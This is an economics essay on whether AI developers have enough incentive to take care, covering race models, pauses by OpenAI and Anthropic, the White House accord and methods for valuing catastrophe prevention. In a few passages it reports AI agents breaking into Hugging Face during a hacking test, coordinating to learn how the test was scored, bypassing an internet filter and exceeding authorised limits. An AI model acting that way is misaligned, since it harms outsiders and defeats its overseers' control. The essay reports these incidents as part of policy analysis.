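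Investors could refuse to fund a reckless company, but they might also avoid one that falls behind. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company's shares rose 15.9 per cent on 30 November, the day Amodei announced that it had delayed training its next model for safety reasons. The rise is poor evidence that investors reward caution, because an index provider was adding the shares to its indexes the same day, which forced some funds to buy them. It does suggest that investors did not see the delay as a serious loss.

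Finally, a global catastrophe could kill the developer's own staff and their families. This gives anyone who believes the danger is real a strong motive to prevent it, but the staff and their families would suffer only a tiny part of the harm. A company with 5,000 employees employs about one in every 1.6 million people in the world. Stopping alone would also do little to protect the staff if a competitor then built the same system. Trout notes that the heads of the leading companies say the race could decide humanity's fate. A leader who thinks a careless competitor would otherwise win may conclude that the safest choice is to go faster.

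### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

These motives do more to prevent what Trout calls product accidents, which hurt a company's customers, than non-product accidents, which hurt outsiders. In the simplest economic models, customers know how dangerous a product is and pay less for a dangerous one. If a flaw costs the average customer $30 a year, customers will pay $30 a year less for the product, so even without lawsuits the developer has the right incentive to fix any flaw it can repair for less than that per customer. Outsiders don't buy the product, so the risk to them doesn't lower the price the developer can charge.

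Care tends to fall further below the efficient level when customers can see less of a product's safety. Competition can raise or lower spending on safety. Companies with very similar products may compete on safety and even spend too much on it. But when more companies divide the market, each has fewer customers over whom to spread the cost of safety research. A $1 billion project that saves $4 per customer is worthwhile for a developer with 300 million customers but not for one with 200 million.

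In July 2026, OpenAI's agents caused a non-product accident much like Trout's example of a model that escapes during testing. During a test of their hacking ability, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

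Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face must therefore have borne the first costs of dealing with the intrusion, although it had no part in the test. Compensation could move those costs to OpenAI, which is rich enough to pay for an incident of this size. The attack shows that a test can harm an outsider before the developer notices. It also affected OpenAI later, by interrupting its training and drawing closer attention from regulators.

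### Why two careful companies might still race

Even developers that would lose heavily from a disaster may take too little care if they are competing to release first. Suppose two developers are each worth $500 billion and have equally good models nearly ready. Each can release its model now or spend six more months testing it. Together they will make $100 billion of profit, which they will share equally if they release at the same time. If only one waits, the other will get $70 billion of it.

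Suppose also that each untested release adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would turn the public against the industry and destroy both companies. Each untested release then costs each company $5 billion in expected losses. The table shows what each company would earn after those losses.

| | B tests for six months | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A tests for six months | A: $50 billion, B: $50 billion | A: $25 billion, B: $65 billion |
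| A releases now | A: $65 billion, B: $25 billion | A: $40 billion, B: $40 billion |

A earns $15 billion more by releasing now, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both release and earn $40 billion each, although both would have preferred to test and earn $50 billion each.

If the disaster would also cost outsiders $1 trillion, each untested release causes $20 billion of expected harm. The developer responsible bears $5 billion of it, its competitor $5 billion and outsiders $10 billion. If the disaster would cost outsiders $10 trillion, the developer's share falls from a quarter to less than 5 per cent.

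An agreement between the developers could end the race without removing the externality. Suppose six months of testing also cost each company $12 billion in delayed sales. Each would then earn $38 billion if both tested and $40 billion if both released now, so they would release now even if they could make a binding promise to wait. But testing would reduce their combined earnings by only $4 billion and save outsiders $20 billion in expected losses.

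### When the race would not happen

The result depends on how much a developer gains by releasing first. In the example, a developer that releases early gains $20 billion of the market and has an expected loss of $5 billion. If releasing first were worth less than $5 billion, each developer would test whatever the other did. Both would also test if an untested release added more than 4 percentage points to the risk, or if each company had more than $2 trillion to lose. A developer with a long lead has less reason to skip testing, because it can finish testing and still release first.

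The developers may also have reason to be cautious if they expect to face the same choice with every new model, because each can threaten to stop waiting once the other cheats. Cheating gains a developer $15 billion once and then costs it $10 billion in every later round, so the threat works if each round matters to them at least 60 per cent as much as the one before. It fails if the first winner keeps the whole market, or if nobody can tell who skipped the tests. A law could also end this race by imposing a fine of more than $15 billion for releasing an untested model, provided the fine was certain to be imposed.

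The table also assumes that both companies agree about the danger. A developer that thinks the risk is close to zero sees no reason to wait, even if its competitor waits. Developers that fear the danger enough may all wait without an agreement to do so. The table shows how a co-ordination failure could arise, but establishing whether one has arisen requires evidence about real companies.

### Evidence that developers restrain themselves

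OpenAI paused work several times in 2026. In August it said it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, for two weeks. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. In September, an agent bypassed an internet filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models where tools were involved.

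Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

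These decisions were probably expensive, so it is hard to argue that developers care only about speed. But OpenAI paused training after its agents had already broken rules or harmed an outsider. Customers would also dislike a model that exceeds its authority, so the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra could have been an ordinary product decision. The pauses are good evidence that developers respond to problems they can see, but weaker evidence that they would guard against rare disasters that give no warning.

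Anthropic's November delay is better evidence, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. The company postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. It wanted time to protect the model from theft and to make it behave more reliably as intended. According to UA.News, dozens of engineers who had worked on making models more capable moved to safety and security teams, and more than 100 other employees were moving. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the lost time.

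Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. It accepts that Anthropic probably delayed something, since the prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month and false statements to investors carry legal risks. But the company decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough.

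The delay is also small compared with the increase in speed. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that rate applied to all of a company's work, the company could stop completely for six weeks of the year and still make about 77 per cent more progress than in the previous year.

Anthropic had made a longer sacrifice earlier in the year when, according to Amodei, it held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. This shows that a developer will sometimes accept losing ground to competitors, but Anthropic could wait partly because it was ahead. The race model predicts that caution will be easiest for a leader, so the behavior of a company without a lead would be a harder test.

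### Evidence of a co-ordination failure

Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, it adopted a policy under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A company that would pause with a lead but not without one is behaving much as predicted in the table. Anthropic could reply that stopping alone would let less careful companies take the market without making anyone safer. If it is right, no single developer can solve the problem.

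Many people inside the industry describe the same problem. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country faces strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research across the industry. Employees may exaggerate the danger, but they know better than outsiders how competition affects safety decisions.

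In September, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry agreement on the pace of progress, and co-operation between governments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with him and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

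A company gives up little by publicly calling for restraint, and it may have other reasons to do so. Critics suspect that established developers want rules that would keep out competitors. UA.News also cites the journalist Reed Albergotti, who argues that slower development would suit the companies' finances because each improvement costs far more than the last. Both explanations could be partly true, and both are consistent with the race model, in which developers would also earn more if all of them slowed down.

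Not all rivals slowed down in practice. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published on a partisan website, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was delaying its next model. But these releases are weak evidence of how carefully Google tested the models, and Anthropic also kept releasing products.

A voluntary agreement among developers to slow down might count as illegal collusion, and UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether one would be lawful. If competition law is the main obstacle to such an agreement, the government could remove that obstacle without writing a new safety standard.

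The companies would also need to check that everyone was keeping the agreement. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed limiting how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence and raising the limit as safety methods improved. It suggested tracking the systems' intelligence by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that companies calculate perplexity differently, so a competitor's figure would be hard to compare. Amodei, by contrast, wants Congress to set binding rules, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days.

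American rules would not bind developers in China. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind American ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. If so, a one-year American lead is too short, and only an international agreement could provide enough time. A domestic agreement might work if a few extra months of testing would be enough.

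### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a one-page voluntary agreement. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, and to have an internal team make sure the monitoring works. An outside auditor will assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board will oversee repairs.

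The accord could provide better information, particularly to directors who would otherwise rely on what managers tell them. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies met government officials on 3 December and agreed on deadlines. They are to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. These deadlines make it easier for outsiders to notice if the companies break their promises.

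But the accord does little to change the payoffs in the race. It does not require a company to delay a release, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding". In the example, a developer gained $15 billion by skipping the tests, so the people in charge would have to value meeting a moral obligation at more than that to run them.

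The accord also does not choose a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company could therefore pass a different test, and its competitors could not easily tell whether it had been as careful as they were. The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards. If they adopted the same tests and published the results, they could start to detect cheating, which would make the threat to stop waiting more credible.

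The accord might also lead to stronger measures. According to its text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A federal task force is considering whether existing liability law can hold AI companies accountable and is due to report in early February 2027. For now, the accord relies mostly on the private motives it was supposed to strengthen.

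### Evidence that could settle the question

The events of 2026 are consistent with developers having enough reason to fix visible faults and sometimes to accept costly delays, but their own statements suggest that competition limits how long they will wait. The table lists observations that would support one explanation over the other.

| What to observe | If developers' own motives are enough | If the race weakens them |
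|---|---|---|
| Safety spending when a rival is close behind | It stays about the same | It falls, or moves towards faults that customers notice |
| Timing of expensive pauses | Before incidents as well as after them | Mostly after incidents, or when the company has a clear lead |
| Precautions in tests before release | As strict as those for products on sale | Weaker, because customers are not at risk |
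| Effect of a safety rule that binds every competitor | Little change in precautions | A large increase in precautions |

Safety spending would be the most direct test of whether competition makes developers less careful, but simply comparing companies with and without close rivals could mislead. A company may lose its lead because it spends heavily on safety, so careful companies might often have close rivals even if competition made everyone less careful. Researchers could avoid this problem by looking at how a developer's safety work changes after a rival unexpectedly releases a better model. They would need to know how many people and how much computing power the developer assigned to each kind of safety work before and after the release.

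Anthropic's delay is a smaller test. Amodei has said the company will extend it if the security and safety work has not gone well enough by January. Extending it while a rival is pulling ahead would be strong evidence of self-restraint. Starting in January would show little either way unless an outside evaluator could confirm that the safeguards were ready.

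## How much is it worth paying to make a catastrophe less likely?

Even if competition stops developers from taking enough care, a rule requiring more care must still be worth its cost. For a disaster that has never happened, officials can use the switching-value method to find how much the rule would have to reduce the danger to break even.

### Break-even analysis with deaths in it

Suppose a safety rule costs $10 billion a year and is meant to prevent a disaster that would kill 10 million people. If preventing one death is worth $13 million, preventing the disaster is worth $130 trillion. The rule is worth its cost if it reduces the yearly probability of the disaster by at least $10 billion divided by $130 trillion, or 1 in 13,000.

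The value of $13 million per death is close to American practice. The US Department of Transportation uses $13.7 million for analyses in 2024 prices, which would make the threshold 1 in 13,700. A government that valued each death at $2.6 million, which is closer to British practice, would need the risk to fall by 1 in 2,600.

Whether a cut of 1 in 13,000 is plausible depends on how likely the disaster was to begin with.

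| Yearly chance of the disaster without the rule | Share of that chance the rule must remove |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.8 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.7 per cent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 77 per cent |
| 1 in 100,000 | More than all of it |

Someone who believes the first row should accept almost any rule that does some good, while someone who believes the last row should reject even a perfect rule, because removing the whole danger would be worth only $1.3 billion a year. For the rows in between, the decision depends on how well the rule would work. Evidence about audits or tests can help answer that even when people still disagree about the probability of disaster.

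### Why the $130 trillion is contested

The $13 million comes from adding up the payments people accept for small risks. If 10,000 workers each accepted $1,300 a year for an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they would receive $13 million in total.

Multiplying this figure by 10 million gives more than four times the yearly output of the United States. Critics object that nobody could pay that much, but the rule does not require anyone to. Shared among 340 million Americans, the $10 billion comes to about $29 each. If the disaster would kill 10 million of them at random, the break-even cut in its probability lowers each person's yearly risk of death by about 1 in 440,000. This is even smaller than the risks workers accept in exchange for higher wages, so the multiplication is a reasonable shorthand for a modest cut in probability.

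This arithmetic fails when the cut in probability is large. It implies that a policy that lowered the yearly probability by 10 percentage points would be worth $13 trillion a year, or $38,000 per person. Most families could not pay that, and as they got poorer, each remaining dollar would matter more to them, so they would agree to give up less for safety.

The figure also treats 10 million deaths in one event as 10 million separate accidents. A country that lost so many people at once might also lose working hospitals, companies and public offices, which would make $130 trillion too low. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck avoid the multiplication in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2021). They convert deaths into the fall in everyone's consumption that would be equally bad, and estimate that society should be willing to give up 10 per cent or more of its annual consumption to avoid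 major pandemics. Their method also justifies very large spending, but never more than society has.

### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley (2023) use this kind of reasoning in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* to argue that the case for spending more does not depend on giving great weight to future generations. They judge that the United States could spend less than $400 billion over a decade on measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, and reduce the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

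If such a catastrophe would kill half of all Americans, cutting its probability by 0.1 percentage points saves 170,000 lives on average. Valued at $13 million each, those lives are worth $2.2 trillion, more than five times the cost of the measures. The measures would still break even if they cut the risk by about 1 in 5,500. The weak part of the calculation is the estimate of 0.1 percentage points, because it is a judgement about measures that nobody has tried on that scale. The same method would lead someone who thinks the whole risk over the decade is 1 in 10,000 to reject the programme.

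Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, reaches a larger sum in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans in effect gave up about 4 per cent of a year's output to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least that high. If a life is worth $10 million, a person should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's output per head, to avoid a 1 per cent chance of death. Spread over 20 years, the $100,000 comes to $5,000 a year, or more than 5 per cent of output per head.

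That would be the right amount only if it eliminated the risk, and Jones stresses that the answer depends on how effective the spending is. He models different levels of effectiveness and finds that in most of the cases he considers, it is best to spend at least 1 per cent of output a year, or about $300 billion for the United States, even if people care nothing for future generations. Leaving discounting aside, 20 years of this spending would break even if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.18 percentage points. It is far from clear that anyone knows how to spend $300 billion a year on AI safety, so his result supports trying promising measures quickly more than it supports a budget of that size.

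Regulation can also cost society the growth that AI would have brought. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones imagines a technology that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction in each year of use. Society can stop at any time and keep what it has gained. It should carry on as long as

growth rate ÷ yearly risk > value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption

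The left side is 10. The right side starts at about 6 in rich countries and rises as people get richer, because a rich person has more to lose by dying and less use for another dollar. How fast it rises depends on risk aversion. If someone's income halves, an extra dollar becomes worth twice as much to them at a risk aversion of 1, and four times as much at 2.

| Risk aversion | When society should stop | Consumption by then | Chance of extinction it has accepted |
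|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | After 40 years | 55 times as high | 33 per cent |
| 1.25 | After 13 years | 3.8 times as high | 13 per cent |
| 2 | After 4.5 years | 1.6 times as high | 4 per cent |
| 3 | After 2.4 years | 1.3 times as high | 2 per cent |

The second row applies Jones's formula to the value that Freeman and Groom recommend for British appraisals. They think the plausible range for the UK is 1 to 1.5, and the acceptable risk varies several-fold within that range. The table leaves out the possibility that AI lengthens lives. Jones finds that people would accept much more danger from an AI that also cured diseases, because they would then be weighing the years of life they might lose against the years they might gain. The growth rate and the risk are both assumptions. A rule that made AI safer without slowing it would avoid the trade-off between growth and safety.

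### The dismal theorem

All of these calculations multiply each loss by its probability and add up the results. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that for some catastrophes the sum is not finite, a result he called the dismal theorem.

He begins by supposing that yearly changes in living standards follow a bell curve, so extreme falls are vanishingly rare. People with limited data don't know how wide the curve is, so they have to average over many possible widths, and the widest ones contribute most of the extreme falls. The resulting distribution has a fat tail even though the true one does not. More data would narrow the range of possible widths, but records of ordinary years contain little information about the worst years.

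Risk aversion increases the amount worth paying to make a catastrophe less likely. In the formula economists generally use, the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. The amount worth paying therefore depends on whether the probability of deeper falls in consumption shrinks faster than the value of a dollar grows.

The table shows both cases for a risk aversion of 2. In the thin-tailed case, each further halving of income is a tenth as likely as the last. In the fat-tailed case, the probability of n halvings is 1 per cent divided by n³.

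| Income falls to | Value of an extra dollar | Probability, thin tail | Probability × value | Probability, fat tail | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4 | 1 in 100 | 0.04 | 1 in 100 | 0.04 |
| 1/32 | 1,024 | 1 in 1 million | 0.001 | 1 in 12,500 | 0.08 |
| 1/1,024 | About 1 million | 1 in 100 billion | 0.00001 | 1 in 100,000 | 10.5 |
| About 1/1,000,000 | About 1 trillion | 1 in 10²¹ | Almost 0 | 1 in 800,000 | 1.4 million |

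With the thin tail, deeper falls soon add little to the total, but with the fat tail each one eventually adds more than all the milder ones combined, so the total grows without limit. The total measures how much society should give up today for one extra guaranteed dollar in the future. If it is infinite, society should give up everything it can spare to secure that dollar.

This requires a tail so fat that the probability of larger losses falls more slowly than the value of money rises, which is why, as Nordhaus (2010) notes, Weitzman defined fat tails in a new way. He calls a tail fat if the average of e^(sx) is infinite, where x is the size of the loss and s is a positive number. This definition suits a loss measured in halvings, because each further halving multiplies the value of a dollar.

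### Replies to the theorem

Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change, accepts the mathematics but thinks the result holds only under special conditions, when fat tails are combined with strong risk aversion. When it does hold, ordinary analysis cannot be used because the average it relies on does not exist. In his best-known objection, society could deflect an asteroid for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should pay however small the chance of a collision, even if it is far less than one in a trillion. Nobody behaves like this, since people cross roads and fly in aeroplanes, and governments leave many tiny risks alone.

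Pindyck makes a related objection in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011). He argues that it makes little sense to give an extra dollar unlimited value, and that any limit removes the infinite result. A limit also makes the shape of the tail less important. In the table's example, if income could never fall below 1/32 of its present level, the fat tail would add 0.21 to the total and the thin tail 0.07. But a thin-tailed danger that was five times as likely would add 0.33, so society should pay more to protect itself from that danger than from the fat-tailed one. The amount worth paying depends on the total probability of severe losses, which can be high even when the tail is thin.

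Both objections refute the conclusion that society should pay without limit, but they don't restore confidence in ordinary estimates, because someone still has to choose the limit. Ignoring growth and impatience, society should give up about $1.19 today for a guaranteed future dollar with a floor at 1/32 of present income, and about $17 with a floor at 1/1,024. Neither records nor experiments can show which floor is right. With the thin tail, the amount is just over $1.05 with either floor.

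Weitzman did not recommend spending everything. He thought that uncertainty about the tail could easily outweigh the long-debated effects of discounting, and he placed the burden of proof on analysts who ignored it. Weitzman (2009), in *Some Basic Economics of Extreme Climate Change*, added that a small probability can be too large to neglect even when nobody can know it objectively. This is a sensible way to apply the theorem to AI too, as long as it covers the risks of restricting AI as well as the risks of AI itself. Restrictions could conceivably have a fat tail of their own, for instance if humanity later lacked a technology it needed to survive a pandemic. The theorem doesn't show how to choose between two policies that each carry some chance of ruin.

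### Several catastrophes at once

If avoiding one catastrophe is worth nearly all of a society's income, paying to avoid it leaves little for the next. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that even when preventing each of several catastrophes is worth its cost on its own, preventing all of them may be a mistake.

In their model, society can remove a danger by giving up a fixed share of its consumption for ever. Suppose it faces two such dangers and has a risk aversion of 2. Removing either one would be worth 20 per cent of consumption and would cost 18 per cent, so each project passes a separate test. To find the best combination, Martin and Pindyck choose the set of projects with the highest value of

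V = (1 + B₁ + B₂ + …) ÷ [(1 + K₁) × (1 + K₂) × …]

At this level of risk aversion, B is 1/(1 − 0.20) − 1, or 0.25, and K is 1/(1 − 0.18) − 1, or 0.22. Doing nothing gives a V of 1, removing one danger gives 1.025, and removing both gives 1.009, so society should remove only one. The benefits add but the costs multiply, because each project takes its share from people whom the earlier projects have already made poorer. After the first project, removing the second danger is worth only 16.7 per cent of what remains, less than the 18 per cent it costs.

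The effect depends on how much the measures cost. A $10 billion rule costs about 0.03 per cent of American output, so officials lose almost nothing by appraising it alone. But if they accepted costs of 5 per cent of output to reduce the risk from AI, and similar amounts for pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, appraising each separately could lead to a serious mistake.

Removing one extinction risk can make it more valuable to remove another. Suppose humanity faced two independent dangers this century, each with a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone. Removing the first would raise the chance of survival from 25 to 50 per cent, and removing the second would then raise it from 50 to 100 per cent. Removing the second would therefore be worth twice as much once the first was gone. Officials who think AI is one of several existential risks should not assume that spending money on another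 one makes AI safety less valuable.

### The discount rate and the catastrophe inside it

Most precautions cost money now and may prevent harm much later, so their value also depends on the discount rate. Officials divide a benefit that arrives in t years by (1 + r)^t. Until October 2026, the British rate for most policies was 3.5 per cent, which came from the formula

r = δ + μg + L = 0.5 + (1 × 2) + 1

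Here δ reflects impatience, g is the expected growth in consumption per person, and μ measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. L was an allowance for catastrophe. According to Freeman and Groom, it was meant to cover existential risk, individual deaths and the chance that a project becomes obsolete, in unspecified amounts.

Such an allowance makes sense for a bridge. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year of a disaster that leaves nobody to cross it, there is only a 74 per cent chance that anyone will be using it in 30 years. The allowance makes much less sense for a policy to prevent that disaster, because officials would be reducing the value of the policy's benefits to account for the same risk the policy is meant to prevent.

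A better method would let the policy change L. Suppose the whole 1 per cent were a yearly chance of national ruin, and a constant income of £3 trillion a year were at stake. Discounted at 3.5 per cent, that income is worth £85.7 trillion today. A policy that cut the yearly danger from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent would lower the rate to 3.4 per cent and raise the value to £88.2 trillion, a gain of £2.5 trillion. These figures exaggerate, since a constant 1 per cent would mean a 63 per cent chance of ruin within a century and much of L stood for ordinary obsolescence, but they show how large a benefit the standard method could miss.

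In June 2026, Freeman and Groom recommended replacing the formula. They lowered expected growth to 1.5 per cent, raised μ to 1.25 and subtracted 0.5 per cent for rare economic disasters, which gave a rate of 1.875 per cent. They compared this with the return on inflation-linked government bonds, a survey and other countries' rules, and settled on 2 per cent for risk-free benefits.

Under the old formula, a possible catastrophe was a reason to care less about the future, because there might be nobody left to benefit. It is a reason to care more under the new formula, because there might be survivors who are much poorer and need the help. The old formula is right about extinction, but the new one fits most other disasters better.

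Freeman and Groom then add 1 percentage point for the risk of ordinary projects, an adjustment they still call L, which raises the rate from 2 to 3 per cent. For projects that protect society in its worst moments, which they call "social insurance", they instead subtract 0.5 percentage points, lowering the rate to 1.5 per cent. Officials would need the Treasury's permission to use the lower rate.

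Discount rates also fall for benefits in the distant future. HM Treasury described the old schedule as 3 per cent for years 31 to 75 and 2.5 per cent after that. The table compares this schedule with those Freeman and Groom propose.

| Present value of a £1 billion benefit | Old rate (3.5%) | Standard projects (3%) | Social insurance (1.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 10 years | £709 million | £744 million | £862 million |
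| In 30 years | £356 million | £412 million | £640 million |
| In 100 years | £51 million | £78 million | £339 million |

For slow dangers such as climate change, the choice of discount rate can determine whether prevention is worth its cost. The rate matters much less for an AI disaster that might happen within ten years. Moving from the old rate to the lowest one raises the value of preventing such a disaster by 22 per cent, while estimates of its probability can differ by a factor of a hundred.

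The lower discount rate also captures little of what makes social insurance valuable. If a disaster halved everyone's income, an extra pound would be worth about 2.4 times as much as usual, whether the disaster came next year or in 2090. The lower rate adds only about 1.5 per cent to the value of a benefit next year, and a benefit must be almost 60 years away before the lower rate makes it 2.4 times as valuable as it would be at the standard rate. Freeman and Groom point out that officials can adjust the benefits instead of the rate. That would be more accurate for a disaster that might come soon. For the largest and most complex policies, they want officials to analyse the effects on welfare directly rather than rely on any standard rate.

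Actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers and pension funds, liked the idea. *Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026), from Britain's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), gives flood defences and public health preparedness as examples of social insurance and recommends testing policies against a range of scenarios. It warns that practical and consistent methods for valuing resilience will be hard to develop.

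EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026) reports that the Treasury published a 19-page response to the discount rate review on 28 October 2026. The Treasury updated the Green Book's approach to discounting the same day. The University of York (2026), where Freeman works, says the Budget confirmed the cut in the headline rate to 3 per cent. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years.

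The cut in the headline discount rate makes any benefit 30 years away worth 16 per cent more, whether it comes from a railway or from preventing a pandemic, so it does not favour protection from disaster over other long-term spending. The 1.5 per cent rate would help sponsors of a frontier AI law more, but they would first have to persuade the Treasury that the law was social insurance. They could argue that it resembles the review's examples of pandemic preparedness and counter-terrorism. A broad law about everyday uses of AI would have a much weaker claim to be social insurance.

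### Choosing without probabilities

Some people think the probability of an AI catastrophe is so uncertain that officials should not use any estimate of it. The best-known rule for such cases is maximin, under which officials choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

The example below gives the losses from three policies, in billions of dollars. A policy's regret is its loss minus the smallest loss under any of the three in the same circumstances.

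| Policy | Loss if AI is safe | Loss if AI is dangerous | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 700 |
| Safety standard | 10 | 500 | 500 | 200 |
| Ban | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |

Officials would choose the ban under maximin but the safety standard under minimax regret, the rule of making their worst regret as small as possible. So officials who give up on probabilities still have to choose between rules that lead to different policies. Minimax regret is also odd in that adding a new option can change the ranking of the old ones, even if nobody would choose the new one.

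The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama, argues in *Maximin* (2020) that maximin is usually a terrible guide. It would generally make people worse off, he says, because it ignores how unlikely the worst case is and how much they give up to avoid it. He allows that it may make sense when the worst outcomes are catastrophic and officials cannot assign probabilities, but even then he hesitates if avoiding those outcomes means losing very large gains. A new technology might bring "miracles" as well as disasters, and a rule based only on the worst case gives the miracles no weight.

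The economist John Harsanyi made the general objection in 1975 that someone who followed maximin would take a miserable job at home over an excellent one in another city, because the flight there might crash. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends the rule in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), but only under three conditions. Some of the options must carry a realistic risk of unacceptable outcomes, officials must have little reason to trust any probabilities, and people must care relatively little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees. The last condition is the hardest to meet in the case of AI, because someone with an incurable disease may care a great deal about what faster research could bring.

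Maximin also can't be used to choose between options that have the same worst case. If a careless rival would still build the same system after one country banned it, human extinction is the worst outcome with or without the ban.

Officials usually know something about the risk, and a rough range is often enough to choose a policy. In the example, the safety standard has the lowest expected loss if the chance that AI is dangerous is between about 2 and 59 per cent. Two people who put that chance at 5 and 50 per cent should therefore support the same policy, despite their disagreement about AI. Only people whose estimates fall outside the range have reason to prefer no rule or a ban.

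### Paying to wait and learn

Officials may also be able to delay a decision until they know more. Economists call this ability a real option, by analogy with financial options, which give their owners the right to buy or sell later. Freeman and Groom, discussing environmental policy, say that valuing the option to wait suits irreversible losses better than standard discounting does.

Suppose a new AI system would bring $50 billion of benefits, but has a 1 in 20 chance of a hidden flaw that would cause $600 billion of irreversible harm. Releasing it now is worth $50 billion minus an expected $30 billion of harm, or $20 billion, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Suppose also that a year of testing would reveal any flaw and cost $5 billion in delayed benefits. The developer would then release the system only if it was sound, which is worth 95 per cent of $45 billion, or about $43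 billion. Testing first is therefore worth more than twice as much as releasing now.

The test does not have to be perfect to justify a year's delay. If it caught half of all flaws, the system would be worth about $29 billion, compared with $20 billion if released immediately. Waiting would still be better if the test caught 18 per cent of flaws. A 90-day delay would cost about $1.25 billion in delayed benefits, so a test that caught 5 per cent of flaws in that time would justify the wait. But if testing revealed nothing, a year's delay would reduce the system's value from $20 billion to $15 billion.

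The case for waiting therefore depends on how good the research done in the meantime is. Developers may learn about some faults only after many people have used a system, in which case a limited release could teach them more than another year in the laboratory. Waiting can also have irreversible effects, because a cautious country may lose a lead it cannot regain.

In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (2000), Pindyck weighed two kinds of irreversibility against each other. Irreversible damage is a reason to regulate early, while compliance spending that firms cannot recover is a reason to wait, in case the danger turns out to be small. For frontier AI, the balance depends on the type of rule. A company can stop filing incident reports as soon as they prove unnecessary, but a ban could go on harming the industry long after its repeal.
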